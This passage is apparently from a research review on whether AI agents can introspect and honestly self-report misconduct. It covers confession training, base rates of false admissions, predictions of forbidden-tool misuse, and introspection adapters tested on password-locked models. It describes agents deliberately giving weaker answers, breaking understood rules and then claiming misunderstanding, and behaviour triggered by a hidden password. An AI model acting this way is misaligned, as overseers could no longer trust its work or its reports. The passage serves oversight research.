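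Other misconduct may leave no sign in the log. An agent might deliberately give a weaker answer than it could, or break a rule it understood and then claim to have misunderstood it. To admit this accurately, the agent would need information from its activations or weights. Training that rewards admissions in general could make an agent more willing to admit misconduct without giving it access to this information.

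Nguyen and colleagues cite *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) as one of the few studies of self-reports about safety-relevant behaviour. A high rate of admission alone would not show that such training works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent runs involve misconduct. An agent that admits to 90 per cent of those but confesses falsely in 5 per cent of the others would produce 45 true admissions and about 48 false ones. To test for introspection, researchers would also need a second model to judge the same logs. They could present the agent with another agent's log as its own. If it confessed just as readily, it would be recognising misconduct in the text rather than recalling its own.

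A result from Blandfort and Pawar suggests that a model can have relevant information but not state it when asked directly. After training on its own answer rates, Gemma 4 31B still gave no useful answer when asked from a description how often it would misuse a forbidden tool. But when it had to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to misuse, the correlation with its behaviour rose from 0.11 to 0.63. When it saw the exact test items, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72. The information may have been general knowledge about AI agents. The gain was also not reliable across models, as Llama's correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.13 with the items shown.

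*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train a model to give reports that it could not produce by rereading a log. Researchers make many copies of a model M and add to each a small set of weights Δᵢ that gives it a known behaviour bᵢ. They keep these weights fixed and train one further set, A, so that M + Δᵢ + A describes bᵢ for every copy. They test A by adding it to copies not used to train it, and another model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10. The study includes a group of 28 models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password.

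If the prompt contains no example of the behaviour, an accurate description of a new copy must come from the copy's weights or from a guess. A could guess by learning what kinds of behaviour researchers tend to install and choosing among them, so the best test uses behaviours unlike any in the training set. Even if A passes that test, it may work more like an instrument for reading a model than a way for the model to read itself, because, as Geiping points out, such adapters are not part of the model they describe. An overseer could use A in either case, but an accurate description from M + Δᵢ + A would not show that M + Δᵢ could answer honestly without A.
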